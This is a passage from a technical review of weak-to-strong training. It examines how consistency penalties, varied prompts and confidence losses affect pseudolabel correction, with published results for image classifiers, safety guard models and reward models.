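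Liu and colleagues reduced the problem without knowing which images belonged to the minority. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they retrained the student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss function that penalises confident disagreement with a pseudolabel less heavily. The retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative gain ranged from 4.3 per cent on a dataset of faces to 11.7 per cent on ImageNet-9, a set of objects with altered backgrounds. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose by a relative 21 per cent.

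The choice of retraining examples mattered most when the teacher was biased and the student's data was balanced. In that setting on Waterbirds, retraining on all the examples instead of only the confident ones lowered average accuracy by 4.8 points and accuracy on the worst combination by 8.6 points. The confident examples were almost all typical photographs with correct pseudolabels, so selecting them removed most of the cases where the background had misled the teacher.

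## Can training make the student consistent, and does that improve correction?

Researchers can try to lower a student's flip rate with consistency regularisation, which adds a penalty for inconsistency to the training objective. Each training step generates a variant of an input, runs the student on both versions and measures how far the two predictions differ. It then adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the sum of its misfit to the pseudolabel and the difference between its predictions, with the difference multiplied by a chosen weight. The penalty needs no label, so it also works on inputs that the teacher left unlabelled.

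The quality of the variants limits how well the penalty can work. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) notes that a popular method of this kind, unsupervised data augmentation, usually relies on alterations already known to work on the dataset. Adversarial training is a special case that looks for a small change to the input with a large effect on the prediction and penalises that effect.

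### The penalty in theory

Wei and colleagues built the consistency condition into training in this way. Let R be their measure of inconsistency, the share of inputs for which at least one permitted alteration changes the student's label. As before, e is the student's disagreement with the teacher and α is the teacher's error rate. Training minimises

(m + 1)/(m − 1) · e + 2m/(m − 1) · R − α.

Here m is an expansion factor, on a different scale from Lang and colleagues' c. Any small set of inputs in a class has a neighbourhood at least m times as probable as the set. The theorem requires m to be above 3 and the teacher to be wrong on less than a third of each class. Training doesn't require knowing α, because it is the same for every student.

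Wei and colleagues prove that the student's true error is at most the value of this objective. With m = 5, the objective is 1.5e + 2.5R − α. If the teacher is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs, a student that disagrees with it on 10 per cent and never changes its answer between variants of an input has an error of at most 5 per cent. If 2 per cent of inputs have a variant that flips the student's answer, the limit rises to 10 per cent, the teacher's own error rate, so the theorem no longer guarantees any correction.

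The best possible student does at least as well on this objective as the true labelling. The true labelling disagrees with the teacher on exactly a fraction α of the inputs, and it almost never flips if the classes are well separated. The best student's error is therefore at most about 2α/(m − 1), which is half the teacher's error when m is 5.

The theorem guarantees correction only if R is below α(m − 3)/(2m), even for a student that corrects every mistake and adds none. The theorem never uses a value of m above 1/α, so R must be below 3.5 per cent when the teacher is wrong on 10 per cent of every class. The MNLI classifiers had an any-of-5 flip rate of 12.9 per cent on the pairs they first got right. Training would have to cut such a rate by nearly three quarters to meet that limit, and by more once R counted every permitted variant instead of five.

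### How far flips fall

Pinneri and Louizos trained their six guard models to be more consistent. They scored each reply and its paraphrases with the guard model, combined the scores into one target, and trained a small set of added weights to move every score towards that target. This used no safety labels. The table shows the published average flip rate and the accuracy on BeaverTails, the benchmark with human labels, before and after training.

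| Guard model | Average flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 50.9 → 18.2% | 68.7 → 72.0% |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 44.5 → 24.7% | 72.5 → 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4 → 15.2% | 79.9 → 79.8% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9 → 9.1% | 80.8 → 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0 → 6.5% | 48.0 → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8 → 15.7% | 47.7 → 49.1% |

The flip rates fell by 45 to 81 per cent, but these rates are averages that weight the three score ranges equally. Training also moves replies between ranges, so the before and after figures for each range cover different replies. The share of all replies that flipped may have fallen by much more or much less.

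The gains carried over only partly to styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. Of the 18 flip rates for these styles (three ranges for each of six models), 14 fell and four rose. Three of the increases were in the confident "safe" range, where the rate rose from 6.5 to 10.0 per cent for LLaMA Guard 8B, from 13.3 to 17.0 for LLaMA Guard 1B, and from 18.9 to 26.9 for Granite Guardian 8B. That range probably holds most of the replies, so these three models may have flipped more often overall on unfamiliar styles after training.

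Wu and colleagues trained their reward model with a similar penalty, the squared difference between its scores for a reply and a paraphrase of that reply. They weighted this penalty ten times as heavily as the fit to the human rating. The table shows ranking accuracy with and without the penalty. The middle column is approximate because it is the accuracy on original inputs minus the published drop in accuracy under paraphrase.

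| Type of input | Original | Paraphrased | All alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6 → 90.5% | 89 → 89% | 78.3 → 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6 → 66.4% | 64 → 60% | 54.1 → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9% | 73 → 75% | 75.3 → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9% | 82 → 79% | 65.9 → 69.1% |

The only alterations used in training were paraphrases, but the penalty reduced the accuracy lost on ordinary chat across all the alterations from 15.3 to 7.9 points. Adding the paraphrases as extra examples instead, each with its original's rating, reduced the loss only to 12.2 points. When Wu and colleagues used each model to guide a chatbot's replies, a judge model rated the replies guided by the penalised model as better in up to 59 per cent of comparisons.

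But accuracy on the original inputs fell in all four categories. On paraphrases, which the penalty targets, accuracy rose slightly or stayed level in two categories and fell in the other two. Part of the apparent gain in robustness therefore comes from lower accuracy on the original inputs. Wu and colleagues put more trust in the scores on altered inputs, because a model can do well on the original benchmark by exploiting its quirks. They may be right, but they never trained their reward model on the benchmark, so overfitting is a less obvious explanation here than for the leading models they tested.

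### Varying the template

Training can also reduce sensitivity to the instruction. In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) had ten language models write several hundred prompts for each task and kept about a ninth of them for testing. They then fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on correct labels, switching to a random training prompt every few steps, with no explicit penalty for inconsistency. The table gives the mean and standard deviation (after the ± sign) of accuracy across the unseen test prompts.

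| Task | One human-written prompt | Varied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 92.4 ± 2.8% | 93.8 ± 0.7% |
| PIQA | 77.9 ± 2.4% | 89.3 ± 0.6% |
| WinoGrande | 78.2 ± 8.0% | 82.1 ± 0.8% |
| RACE, middle school | 79.9 ± 6.3% | 87.3 ± 2.2% |
| RACE, high school | 81.1 ± 4.5% | 85.2 ± 1.7% |

The average standard deviation over the five tasks fell from 4.8 to 1.2 points. Accuracy averaged 87.5 per cent with varied training prompts, against 81.9 per cent with the human-written prompt. Part of this gain came from avoiding a poor training prompt, since the best of three methods for choosing a single prompt averaged 83.3 per cent.

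Explicitly penalising inconsistency may generalise better than only training on varied prompts. Aissi and colleagues trained one set of agents on four prompt formats. They trained another set on a single format, with a penalty for differences in the model's internal representations of the same situation across all four. With a fifth format that neither set had seen, the penalised agents succeeded more often at household tasks: 92 against 77 per cent for the smallest model, 86 against 80 for the middle one and 76 against 66 for the largest.

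These methods would do little for correction in weak-to-strong training, because a change of template seldom changes the pseudolabel.

### Consistent and wrong

A student that gives the same answer every time never flips. When the classes are balanced, such a student fits the pseudolabels too poorly to be favoured by training, but this may not hold when one class is rare. Suppose the teacher labels 3 per cent of replies "unsafe". A student that always answers "safe" disagrees with the teacher on only those replies, which adds 4.5 points to the objective when m is 5. A student that matches every pseudolabel but flips on at least one variant for 2 per cent of replies adds 5 points, so training would favour the student that never detects an unsafe reply.

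Something like this happened when Pinneri and Louizos used the average score of a reply's paraphrases as the training target. LLaMA Guard 8B scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21, which counts as "unsafe", but scored two rewordings at 0.90 and 0.88. The average of the three is 0.66, so training towards it would teach the model to call all of them "safe". Averaging often gave the lowest flip rates, but it raised scores so much that some models had no confident "unsafe" verdicts left. Accuracy fell by a relative 0.7 per cent in the larger models and 1.3 per cent in the smaller ones.

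The results in the first table come from a more cautious target. It is set at roughly the 25th percentile of the paraphrases' scores when a few are much higher than the rest, the 75th when a few are much lower, and the 40th otherwise. With this target, accuracy rose by a relative 2.7 per cent in the larger models and 2.4 per cent in the smaller ones. Both targets made the models more consistent, so consistency alone can't explain why accuracy rose with this target and fell with the other. In most cases the cautious target favours "unsafe", a preference that came from the researchers, not from the paraphrases.

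The same danger exists when the student learns from pseudolabels. In the sarcastic version of the hundred-review example, a student that copies all 20 of the teacher's mistakes scores perfectly on both parts of the training objective. A student that labels the sarcastic reviews correctly is just as consistent, but it scores worse because it disagrees with the teacher on 20 reviews. The bound from Theorem B.1 allows for this, since it is 20 per cent for the copying student even though that student's non-robust share is zero.

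A consistency penalty can even add mistakes. Suppose the teacher mislabels three of five paraphrases of a review. A student that copies the teacher makes three errors. If a strong penalty forces the student to give all five the same answer, the student fits the pseudolabels best by predicting the majority label, which is wrong for all five. The penalty spreads the more common label in a neighbourhood, so it helps only where most of the nearby pseudolabels are correct.

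The effect of the penalty also depends on whether the variants have their own pseudolabels. If a researcher generates four paraphrases of a mislabelled review and leaves them unlabelled, the easiest way for the student to satisfy the penalty is to give the wrong label to the review and all four paraphrases. If the teacher also labels the paraphrases, and gets them right, the correct labels outnumber the wrong one four to one. Wei and colleagues' objective measures disagreement over the whole data distribution, where every paraphrase has a pseudolabel. A real training run has only a sample, and depends on the student generalising from correctly labelled reviews elsewhere.

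### Does more consistency bring more correction?

Training can make the student consistent on images. Wei and colleagues trained a teacher on one kind of labelled image and used the teacher to label another kind. They then trained a new network of the same design on those pseudolabels, with and without a penalty for changing its answer under small adversarial changes to the image. The table gives accuracy on the second kind of image.

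| Task | Teacher | Student, no penalty | Student, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 35.8% | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| Handwritten digits to digits on busy backgrounds | 57.3% | 60.7% | 79.8% |
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 85.4% | 92.3% | 97.6% |
| Synthetic digits to house numbers | 86.3% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| Synthetic to real road signs | 77.8% | 85.7% | 90.5% |
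| Objects, STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 58.7% | 62.0% | 62.3% |

The penalty improved accuracy on all six tasks, by between 0.3 and 19.1 points. The size of the gains is uncertain because these are single runs and Wei and colleagues used true labels to choose the settings and the stopping point. When they dropped the pseudolabels but kept a penalty of this kind, the original labelled images and a reward for confident answers, accuracy was lower than the teacher's on five of the six tasks, and on road signs it fell to 42.8 per cent.

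In a separate test, Wei and colleagues collected computer-generated images that the teacher got wrong but that closely resembled one it got right. After training with the penalty, the student labelled 67 per cent of them correctly, and it did better on those closest to their correctly labelled neighbour. The neighbourhood theory predicts this pattern, but the test doesn't show how much the penalty contributed, because it didn't include a student trained without the penalty.

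The most direct evidence on language models in weak-to-strong training comes from an appendix to a paper by Burns and colleagues. They had the strong students rephrase their own inputs and penalised them for answering the two versions differently. This did not improve results on the datasets they selected.

The result from Burns and colleagues is only weak evidence that consistency doesn't matter. They call these trials preliminary and say they did not tune each method well. They report no flip rates for this test, so the penalty may not have made the students more consistent, or the students may already have been consistent enough. The rephrasings may also have rarely changed the teacher's label, which would have left few links between good and bad inputs for the penalty to act on.

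The error bound is another reason to expect modest gains. For the negative film reviews, cutting the non-robust share by 10 percentage points lowers the bound by 2.3 points if expansion stays the same. That reduction would be cancelled if the penalty also raised the student's disagreement with the teacher by 1.9 points. Lowering the bound also may not reduce the student's error, which may already have been well below it. The penalty could also help by ruling out students that copy the teacher on isolated inputs, which might raise c.

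### Rewarding confidence instead

The method that worked best for Burns and colleagues on language tasks does not compare variants at all. Their auxiliary confidence loss trains the student partly on its own current answers:

loss = (1 − w) · CE(f(x), teacher's label) + w · CE(f(x), student's own answer).

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between a prediction and a target, and f(x) is the student's predicted probability. The student's own answer is that probability rounded to 0 or 1. The loss is equivalent to training on a mixture of the teacher's label and the student's own answer, with weight w on the student's answer. This weight starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students. If the teacher gives a review an 80 per cent chance of being positive but the student leans towards negative, a w of 0.75 makes the target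 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and training pushes the student further towards negative.

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this loss raised the median share of the accuracy gap recovered from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. The students agreed with their teachers less often, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a few cases they matched the correct answers more often than they matched the labels they had trained on. But when teacher and student were close in size, the loss made little difference or made results slightly worse.

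This loss can also reinforce a wrong answer, since it strengthens whatever the student already leans towards. To prevent the student from giving the same answer to everything, Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counts as positive. That suits their balanced datasets, but with other class proportions someone would have to estimate the share of positives. Simpler confidence losses did badly when one class was much more common.

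Wei and colleagues had found a related problem with combining pseudolabels and a consistency penalty. When the student's answer differs from a pseudolabel, training it to fit that pseudolabel keeps its confidence in its own answer low, so the answer still flips easily. These are the inputs where correction takes place. Dropping some of the pseudolabels that the student fitted worst, and training it to be confident on those inputs, raised accuracy by 1.0 to 12.4 points beyond what a strengthened penalty achieved.

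A confidence loss can make flips rarer by moving scores away from the threshold, but it can also make existing flips permanent. Suppose the threshold is 50 per cent, and a student gives a review a 55 per cent chance of being positive but gives a paraphrase of it 45 per cent. A consistency penalty pulls the two scores together, while the confidence loss pushes the first towards 1 and the second towards 0. Burns and colleagues' large gains are therefore no evidence that their students became more consistent.
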